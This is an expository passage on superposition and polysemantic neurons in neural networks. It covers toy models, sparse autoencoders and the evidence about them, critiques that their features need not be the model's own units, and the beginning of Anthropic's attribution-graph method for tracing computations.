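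Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. InceptionV1 provides some evidence that they do. Its ten curve detectors leave gaps at certain angles, and neurons that respond to curves at two different angles partly fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors in those gaps. These detectors are directions that combine several neurons, so nobody could have found them by examining neurons one at a time. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

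Gao reports that Cammarata's own comparison gave the opposite result, with features from sparse autoencoders responding to a range of things several times broader than the original neurons did. Both results could be right, since an autoencoder can recover some precise features while many of its others are broad. The missing curve detectors could also be explained without unrelated things sharing neurons. A curve at an angle between two detectors may activate both weakly, in which case the network records the angle in the combination even though each neuron is easy to read.

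## Five features stored in two dimensions

Nobody has a list of the features that InceptionV1 represents, which is one reason researchers can still disagree about whether its neurons show superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the features themselves. They trained very small networks to compress these features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. They could then check which features each network kept and where it stored them.

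The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, h is a shorter hidden vector, and x′ is the network's reconstruction of x. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The second step uses Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns exchanged, so the network reads each feature along the same direction it used to store it. Together, the two steps are x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where each entry of WᵀW is the overlap (the dot product) of two feature directions.

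Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A feature is *sparse* if it is zero on most inputs. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which stands for how much it would help a real network with its task. Training minimises the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs.

With five features and two hidden coordinates, the number of features the network stores depends on sparsity. When every feature is always present, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results.

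### The pentagon

Suppose the five directions are vectors of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. Neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.309, and features that are not neighbours overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. The overlaps cause *interference*, which means that a reading of one feature also picks up some of the others. If feature 1 has the value 1 and the rest are absent, the five readings before the bias and the ReLU are

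1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309

A bias of −0.309 brings both neighbours down to zero, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero. Only feature 1, the correct one, remains active, but its output of 0.691 is too low. Trained networks compensate by making the vectors slightly longer than 1.

When two features are present, the result depends on which two they are:

| Features present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
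|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active, each adds 0.309 to the other, which cancels the bias, so both outputs are exactly 1. When features 1 and 3 are active, which are not neighbours, each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118. The ReLU turns this into zero, so the network misses both. Feature 2 is absent, but it lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, so its output is 0.309 after the bias.

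This mistake does little harm if features are rare. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, inputs with exactly one feature outnumber inputs with exactly two non-neighbours by (1 − p) to p, which is 9 to 1 when p is 10% and 99 to 1 when p is 1%. A network that stores only two features never confuses them, but it makes an error whenever any of the other three is present. The next table gives the average total error of both options, for equally important features that are either 0 or 1. The two-feature network always outputs the average value for each feature it drops.

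| Chance that each feature is present | Pentagon | Two features stored, three dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.47 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 0.006 | 0.030 |

When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, the best solution arranged the features in a regular pentagon. When they made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly. It dropped the rare feature and arranged the other four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

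### Why the network needs a ReLU

Without the output ReLU, the network's loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first term falls as the network stores more features. The second rises whenever two directions overlap, whether the overlap is positive or negative. Without the ReLU, it is never worth storing more features than there are dimensions. The pentagon works because, with the ReLU, a negative overlap causes no error as long as only one feature is present, and a negative bias can remove a small positive overlap.

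*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which stores two features in the single number h = x₁ − x₂. The network reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the readings are wrong only when both features are present, because h is then 0 and both seem absent. The average error is 2p², compared with p for a network that stores one feature and always reads the other as 0. A linear readout of h can explain only half the variance in each feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the network can recover.

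### How much room each feature gets

Elhage and colleagues measure each feature's share of a dimension as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. For the pentagon, this is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 0.4, so five features share exactly two dimensions. When the researchers stored up to 400 features in 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at fractions such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. They suspected that these neat shapes were partly a quirk of their setup. Scherlis and colleagues studied a related network in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), and it tended to form one large shared block instead. The most important features still got a dimension each, and the least important got none.

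Wider layers have much more room. A space with 1,280 dimensions has only 1,280 directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in this space typically overlap by only about 0.03. If 100 features are present at full strength, however, their combined interference on another feature is typically about 0.3, as large as the overlap between neighbours in the pentagon. A wide layer therefore also needs most features to be absent at any one time. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the required conditions as

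active features ≪ neurons ≪ features

where ≪ means "far fewer than".

### What one coordinate shows

If feature 1 lies along the first axis, the five directions of the pentagon are (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The first coordinate responds to all five features. A value of 0.31 could mean that feature 2 or feature 5 is fully present, or that feature 1 is weakly present.

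In the earlier example of a sentence's positivity and formality, each coordinate also mixed two properties, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees separated them. No rotation can separate the pentagon's features, because five directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) includes this difference in its definition of superposition. The feature directions must overlap, and some decoder must still be able to recover the features to a chosen accuracy. The positivity and formality example fails the first condition because its two feature directions are at right angles, although both of its coordinates look mixed.

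Like the residual stream, the hidden layer that produced the pentagon has no nonlinearity, so its axes are arbitrary. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). They then trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons at each level of sparsity, and kept the best one from each level.

When features were present at least half the time, every neuron stored one feature. When they were present 20% to 50% of the time, three neurons stored one feature each, and the other two neurons shared three features. One of those features activated both neurons, and the remaining two activated one neuron each. At 5% to 8%, all five neurons were polysemantic and together stored eight features. At 4% or less, each feature activated its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so all ten features fit, and each neuron responded to four of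 them.

These experiments show how readable and polysemantic neurons can form in the same network, as they do in real networks. But the hidden ReLU doesn't help with the task. If the hidden layer has a bias, the network learns to keep the neurons' inputs positive, so the ReLU has no effect.

### Computing with shared neurons

Storing a feature is easier than computing something new from it. Elhage and colleagues therefore next trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features of unequal importance, with inputs between −1 and 1. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so the network could handle only 20 features if they didn't share neurons. A few neurons became slightly polysemantic when features were present 10% of the time, and all were highly polysemantic at 0.1%.

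At levels in between, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations would think such a neuron detected only one feature. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 were also much cleaner at high activations than at low ones, though this has other possible explanations.

Some neurons handled two features at once. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 from feature A and −½ from feature B, and output weights of ½ to A's output and 2 to B's. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2. It correctly adds 1 to A's output, but it also adds 4 to B's, which is a large error. If B is −1, the activation is ½, which adds 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. A second neuron corrects the large error, so the two neurons have to be understood together. It uses a strongly negative weight to push B's output below zero when A would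 disturb it, and the output ReLU then sets the negative result to zero.

A network can compute far fewer features in this way than it can store. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute the logical AND of many pairs of features. If only a few features are present at once, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. For networks of fixed depth and precision, the number of ANDs it can compute grows only roughly with the square of its width. This limit applies to a design that must work for every possible ordering of the ANDs, so a network for one particular task may need fewer neurons.

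A trained example came later than the theory. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the advantage came from an unintended mixing of features in the task. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing. With the usual squared error, their network learned 50 features and ignored the other 50, even though each feature was present only 2% of the time. When they trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network learned all 100 about equally well.

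In the second network, each feature strongly activates a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another, the output for the second feature was always the highest. Given the list of which neurons belong to which feature, three numbers were enough to rebuild the network with only 13% more loss. A network whose neurons are all polysemantic can therefore have a short, readable description. The experiment also shows that sparse features and too few neurons don't guarantee computation in superposition, because the loss function also matters. Language models use a different loss from either of the two tested here, so we can't infer from this result which solution they learn.

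### Evidence from language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed evidence in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked for neurons that respond to two-word phrases such as "social security" but not to either word in other phrases. For all 21 phrases they tried, they found neurons that at first seemed to detect the phrase almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron, for example, responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

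Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the text, because each neuron responds to many phrases but few phrases activate all three. Superposition suits this task because there are many possible phrases, and only one two-word phrase can end at any given position. The early layers also had large input weights and strongly negative biases, which the theory predicts for the same reason the pentagon needs a bias of −0.309.

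The middle layers contained neurons that seemed to respond to only one thing, such as French text. Removing one French neuron raised the loss on French by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, so a neuron that detects a property well may still contribute little to the model's behaviour.

Gurnee and colleagues point out that a good result from several neurons doesn't always indicate superposition. A model might represent "living female footballer" with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football". Similarly, the three neurons for "social security" might each detect a finer property that nobody has identified. Shi and colleagues add that the study did not show that the model had more recoverable features than neurons.

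The relationship between model size and loss provides more evidence. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and in a toy model that Liu and colleagues published in 2025, the loss falls in proportion to 1/m as the network gets wider. Shi and colleagues report a similar curve in open language models, with an exponent of 0.91 where the theory predicts 1. This evidence is indirect because the study treated each word fragment as a feature and examined only the models' final matrix.

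Real features also tend to occur together, while most of the toy experiments used independent ones. Prieto and colleagues trained networks to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. Words that often appear together ended up with similar directions, so "December" partly activates the reading for "Christmas". This interference usually helps, because a passage with one word often contains the other. The directions for the months formed a circle, as they do in some language models. The effect was strongest when the hidden layer was very narrow or the researchers used weight decay. These arrangements make superposition harder to recognise, because features that share neurons may be related.

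### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes in a trained model.

Alternatively, the features might fit but not line up with the neurons, as with positivity and formality. Some rotation should then separate all of them completely.

Features can also share a neuron by chance. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can leave several features on the same neuron even when there are more neurons than features. Some kinds of regularisation or noise can then keep them together. If chance is the main cause, repeating the training with new starting weights should change which features share a neuron. But superposition can also produce different groupings from run to run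 when features are independent, so it helps to check which features end up together. Superposition, unlike chance, tends to combine features that rarely occur at the same time.

We can also add neurons, which should reduce the sharing if a shortage of neurons causes it. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) split neurons into smaller ones without increasing the number of nonzero weights. The resulting networks scored lower on measures of polysemanticity and did better on logic tasks. This fits the shortage explanation, but the change also made the connections sparser, which might have helped by itself.

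In language models, unlike image models, a neuron can also look polysemantic because one word has several meanings. A neuron that responds to both a lender and a riverside may simply detect the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared sentences that use the same word in different senses with sentences that use different words for the same meaning. In all nine models they tested, which had up to 70 billion parameters, a shared word made the neurons' activations more similar than a shared meaning did. However, when they corrected a standard measure of polysemanticity for this, only about 10% of the neurons it had flagged in GPT-2 changed category, which they consider a conservative estimate. Shared words also can't explain a neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

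A neuron may also detect one broad concept that people haven't recognised, as Cammarata argues for the cat-and-car neuron. Testing the proposed concept on new inputs would help show whether it does.

The most direct evidence for superposition would come from recovering more features from a layer than it has neurons and showing that the model uses them. This is easy in the toy networks because the researchers chose the features. In a language model, researchers first have to find the features, and sparse autoencoders are the main method they have tried.

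## A one-layer language model split into thousands of features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to recover features from about the simplest language model that has an MLP layer. Their transformer had one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons, many of them polysemantic. One neuron, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

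The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, had first tried to avoid the problem by training models in which neurons typically activated one at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic, because responding to more than one feature can lower a model's loss. Suppose every input contains one of four equally likely features, each followed by its own next word, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right word. If the neuron comes on only for the first feature, the model can give the right word a probability of 1 for that feature and ⅓ for the other three, so the loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and comes on for the first two features, the probability is always ½, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

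Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to take its activations apart.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x is the list of 512 neuron activations for one token (a word or word fragment), f is a list of 4,096 feature activations, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Column i of the matrix D is the direction of feature i and has length 1. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the average of

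|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation of the features, and the constant λ sets the strength of this penalty.

The pentagon of features from the toy networks shows what the second term does. Feature 1 had direction (1, 0), and its two neighbours had directions (0.31, 0.95) and (0.31, −0.95). An autoencoder could reconstruct the vector (1, 0) as feature 1 at a value of 1, or as the sum of the two neighbours at a value of 1.62 each. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is λ for the first and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the single feature. If the directions could have any length, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by lengthening them and shrinking the feature activations.

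Bricken and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 8 billion activation vectors. Some features stopped activating during training, so the researchers periodically restarted them on inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 features never activated on 100 million test examples, and another 292 activated on fewer than one in a million. The researchers left both groups out of their analysis.

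### A feature for Arabic script

One feature, labeled A/1/3450, responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the tokens in the training text are in this script, but they make up 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The feature also misses some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), where another Arabic feature was active instead.

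The researchers then tested how the feature affects the model's output. They multiplied its direction by the weights that lead to the output scores and found that it mainly raises the scores of Arabic characters. When they set the feature to zero on Arabic text, the model became worse at predicting the Arabic tokens. They also gave the model the numbers 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, and the model continued in Arabic script instead of counting.

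No single neuron matches the Arabic script feature. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron and found Arabic script in only one example, for one neuron. The feature's direction has sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose activations follow the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Someone examining the neurons one at a time would almost certainly have missed this feature.

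Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer from different random starting weights, then trained an autoencoder on it. One of that autoencoder's features had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic feature, so the feature is not an accident of one training run. But they chose their detailed examples for being easy to check. A computer can recognise Arabic characters, while there is no simple test for text about fantasy games, which another feature detected.

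### Blind ratings and recovered loss

To find out whether typical features were as clear, one author rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, not only the strongest. The highest possible rating was 14, for a confident and specific explanation that fitted both the inputs and the effects on the output. The researchers also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write explanations and then use them to pick out the tokens that a feature or neuron promotes.

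| Measure | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Median blind rating, out of 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude's accuracy at picking promoted tokens (chance is 50%) | 58% | 74% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in the second model | 0.46 | 0.72 |

A rating of 0 means the rater could not form a hypothesis about the neuron. The difference is large, but the ratings came from one person on the project, and the neurons came from one very small model. Some later ratings of neurons in larger models are much higher.

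Readable features are of limited use if they leave out most of what the layer does. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the neurons' activations, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP layer provides. With the largest autoencoder, which had 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%.

The features depended on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, one covered base64, a code that writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 features, three did. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern the researchers didn't see at first. Larger dictionaries had many more, and one had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the model's features come in tight clusters, which a small dictionary summarises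 and a large one separates. If so, the exact number of features matters less than it seems to, but an autoencoder also doesn't give us a fixed list of the model's parts.

### Larger models and harder tests

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The most famous result, recounted in Grindrod's *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), was a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude. When researchers forced its activation up, Claude talked only about the bridge and even said that it was the bridge. Grindrod adds that such steering is somewhat artificial, because researchers have to push a feature above its usual level, which often breaks the model.

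The autoencoders also lose more of the model's performance than the usual scores suggest. Suppose a model's loss is 2, rises to 12 if we delete a layer's activations, and to 3 if we replace them with reconstructions. By the usual score, the autoencoder has recovered 90% of the loss, but going from 2 to 3 could undo most of what the model gained from training. OpenAI's largest autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million features. With its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

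Another common score is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this score can be just as misleading. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a few extremely large activations put between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Their autoencoder for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the main direction, which was only about 0.1% of the total.

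Delisle and Tan also trained several autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting weights. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Each autoencoder had represented the main direction with different features. When the researchers removed that direction before training, most of the important features recurred across runs. But across whole dictionaries, still only 44% to 68% of features had a match.

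Researchers can check whether an autoencoder finds the right features by testing it on artificial data, where the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) stored 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and some much rarer than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, recovered 43%.

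A more practical test is whether autoencoders help with a task that people care about. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with tricks absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A probe that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information. The team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool.

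Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which tested probes in difficult conditions where readable features seemed likely to help. Autoencoders did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. In a post titled *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare them with.

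Some benchmarks for autoencoders are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from the standard set and found that two could give lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. Most of the others couldn't reliably distinguish similar autoencoders. This makes it hard to know which designs are improvements, but it doesn't explain the DeepMind result, which came from a task with clear right answers.

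### Features of the activations and features of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that the method has a more basic problem. An autoencoder is trained only on the activations of one layer, and its training rewards a compact description of them, which later layers may not use. They therefore distinguish *features of the activations*, which describe patterns in a layer, from *features of the model*, which the model uses in its computations.

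Their simplest example is a layer that represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Suppose later layers read colour and shape separately. Suppose also that blue, red, square and circle each have their own direction, at right angles to the others, so that a blue square is (1, 0, 1, 0). An autoencoder with four features could reconstruct all the objects perfectly in two ways:

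| Dictionary | Features active for each object | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, red, square, circle | 2 | 2λ |
| Blue square, red square, blue circle, red circle | 1 | 1.41λ |

The penalty in the second row is 1.41λ because the direction for "blue square" must have length 1, which makes it (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0), so the feature needs a value of 1.41. This dictionary has the lower penalty whenever λ is above zero, so training will favour it and hide that the model treats colour and shape separately. The connections to later layers then look more complicated than they are. With 20 colours and 20 shapes, a later neuron that detects red would have one connection in the first dictionary and 20 in the second.

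Autoencoders don't always combine features like this. If an input contained three colours and three shapes in every pairing, a dictionary of combinations would need nine active features, while a dictionary of separate colours and shapes would need only six. The autoencoder would then tend to find colours and shapes, even if the model used the combinations. In both cases it finds the sparser description, which may not be the one the model uses.

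The second example is a layer of ten ReLU neurons that together approximate x². Three neurons are enough to show the problem for x between 0 and 3:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), h₃ = ReLU(x − 2)

x² ≈ h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃

This is exact at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and linear in between. At x = 2 the activations are (2, 1, 0), and the weighted sum is 4. The next layer uses only this sum, so only the direction (1, 2, 2) matters. If we changed the activations to (4, 0, 0), the sum would still be 4 and the next layer would compute the same thing.

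An autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations of all three neurons. As x rises from 0 to 3, the activations move along (1, 0, 0), then (1, 1, 0), then (1, 1, 1). The autoencoder would probably learn features for parts of this path, such as "x is between 1 and 2". These would be easy to understand, but none of them would be x². In the version with ten neurons, nine of the ten dimensions have no effect on the next layer.

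Here we could find the right direction by looking at the output weights. This is much harder in a layer where, say, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, each using ten neurons. The groups of neurons overlap, and the next layer reads thousands of directions at once.

### Autoencoders on random networks

If an autoencoder can pick up patterns that the model doesn't use, it might find readable features even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained autoencoders on the randomized models' activations. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to judge whether highlighted tokens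 in new text activated the feature.

The scores for random and trained models were often similar, and in the largest model they overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed the consistent link between the text and the activations.

One likely reason is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is absent most of the time. If an activation vector is a sum of word directions, such as 2u + 3v, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives 2Wu + 3Wv. This is a sum of two new directions with the same coefficients, so an autoencoder can still recover the words. A ReLU disturbs this pattern, but in Heap and colleagues' small experiments, random networks with ReLUs largely kept it and may even have strengthened it.

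The features did differ in the range of tokens they responded to. Those in the random models mostly responded to one token or a few, while those in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting features responded to single tokens, and the team couldn't make much sense of the others.

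Heap and colleagues' result shows that a readable description of what activates a feature is poor evidence that the model learned that feature, though they don't conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. The blind ratings from 2023 have the same weakness, because at most 3 of the 14 points were for the feature's effects on the output.

### Replies from defenders of the method

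Bricken and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. An autoencoder's training doesn't use the model's output, so if removing the Arabic feature harms the prediction of Arabic, the feature must have some connection to what the model does.

Liu and Deng (2026) applied this kind of test more widely in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They multiplied each feature's direction by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it promotes, without running any text through the model. In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". They then removed some of these features as the model ran, in the larger Gemma-2 model and in Llama-3.1-8B. The score of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. For other features of matching strength, the median change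 was 0.02 to 0.13.

These tests are good evidence that many features affect the output, but they can't show that a feature is one of the model's own units. In the coloured shapes example, removing the "red square" feature would change what later layers compute about both colour and shape, as its label suggests, so the feature would pass the test even though the model never uses the combination.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar limit with a test that edits facts. Researchers replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values did as well as normal ones. But this constraint still left room for learning, because a direction of length 1 that has an overlap of 0.8 with its starting point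 can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. The editing test can therefore detect some of what autoencoders learn, but autoencoders with random directions still achieve a surprisingly large part of the normal score.

Another reply is to give the method more information about the model. Some autoencoders train on the model's final output as well as on one layer's activations, and transcoders learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The Apollo researchers think these methods are an improvement but doubt that the basic versions solve all their examples. If colour and shape pass through several layers unchanged, the combined features are still the sparsest description of every layer. They suggest splitting up the weights instead.

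Other defenders question how much the distinction matters. If an autoencoder finds "red square", we have learned that the model represents red things and squares, which we couldn't have read from the neurons. We can then follow the feature's effects to work out how the model uses this information. The Apollo researchers answer that the neurons also contain all the information, and that a decomposition is supposed to show how the model uses it.

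There may also be no single set of units to find. Suppose a model stores 1,000 animals in a space of 50 attributes, such as size and furriness, so that each animal is a particular mixture of them. One part of the model might look up facts about elephants, while another uses furriness to predict allergies. The allergy circuit would connect to hundreds of features in a dictionary of animals, and the elephant circuit would connect to about 50 in a dictionary of attributes. Each dictionary makes one circuit simple and the other complicated, although both circuits read the same activations.

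For some purposes, a feature only has to point a person to something they can check. Smith and colleagues used autoencoder features to find that their harmful and harmless requests differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, and they corrected the data before comparing the probes. It didn't matter whether "ends in a bracket" was one of the model's own units. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also detect flaws like this, so it isn't clear that researchers need an autoencoder even for this purpose.

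## How language models find the capital of the state that contains Dallas

A dictionary of features lists what a model's activations contain, but it doesn't show how the model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps in between and tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

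The model could correctly answer "Austin" in two ways. It could recall that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised that "Austin" goes with "capital" and "Dallas", without using Texas. Both methods give the same answer, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out which one it uses.

### Replacing the MLP layers

The method first replaces the model's neurons with features. It does this with a *transcoder*, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using rarely active units that researchers call features. Sparse autoencoders are less suitable because they re-express the activations at one point in the model, not the computation between points.

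Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. For the third layer, the calculation is

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream, a₃ holds the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷ₃ is the reconstruction of the MLP layer's output. E₃ contains the directions that these features read, and D₁₃ contains the directions along which features from layer 1 write to layer 3. JumpReLU keeps numbers above a threshold and replaces the rest with zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises active features and reconstruction errors, here in every layer's output.

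Transcoders that write to several layers give results that are easier to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a seven-step path in which every feature stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced the whole path with features in the first layer. However, in the ordinary transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does the same, the shorter account is wrong about how it works.

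The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 22%.

### Building and pruning the graph

When transcoders replace all the MLP layers at once, their errors build up. In a smaller 18-layer research model, the version with transcoders chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version, at every layer and position. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each position draws on earlier ones) and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the original outputs on that prompt, though it may compute them differently.

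Fixing these quantities makes the effect of one feature on another linear:

edge = activation of the source feature × weight from source to target

An edge's weight combines the directions the source writes, the fixed attention patterns, and the direction the target reads. A feature's incoming edges add up to its value before the threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3 from a "Dallas" feature, 1 from a "state" feature and −0.5 from an error term. The total is 3.5, mostly from "Dallas". Calculating all the edges gives an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs.

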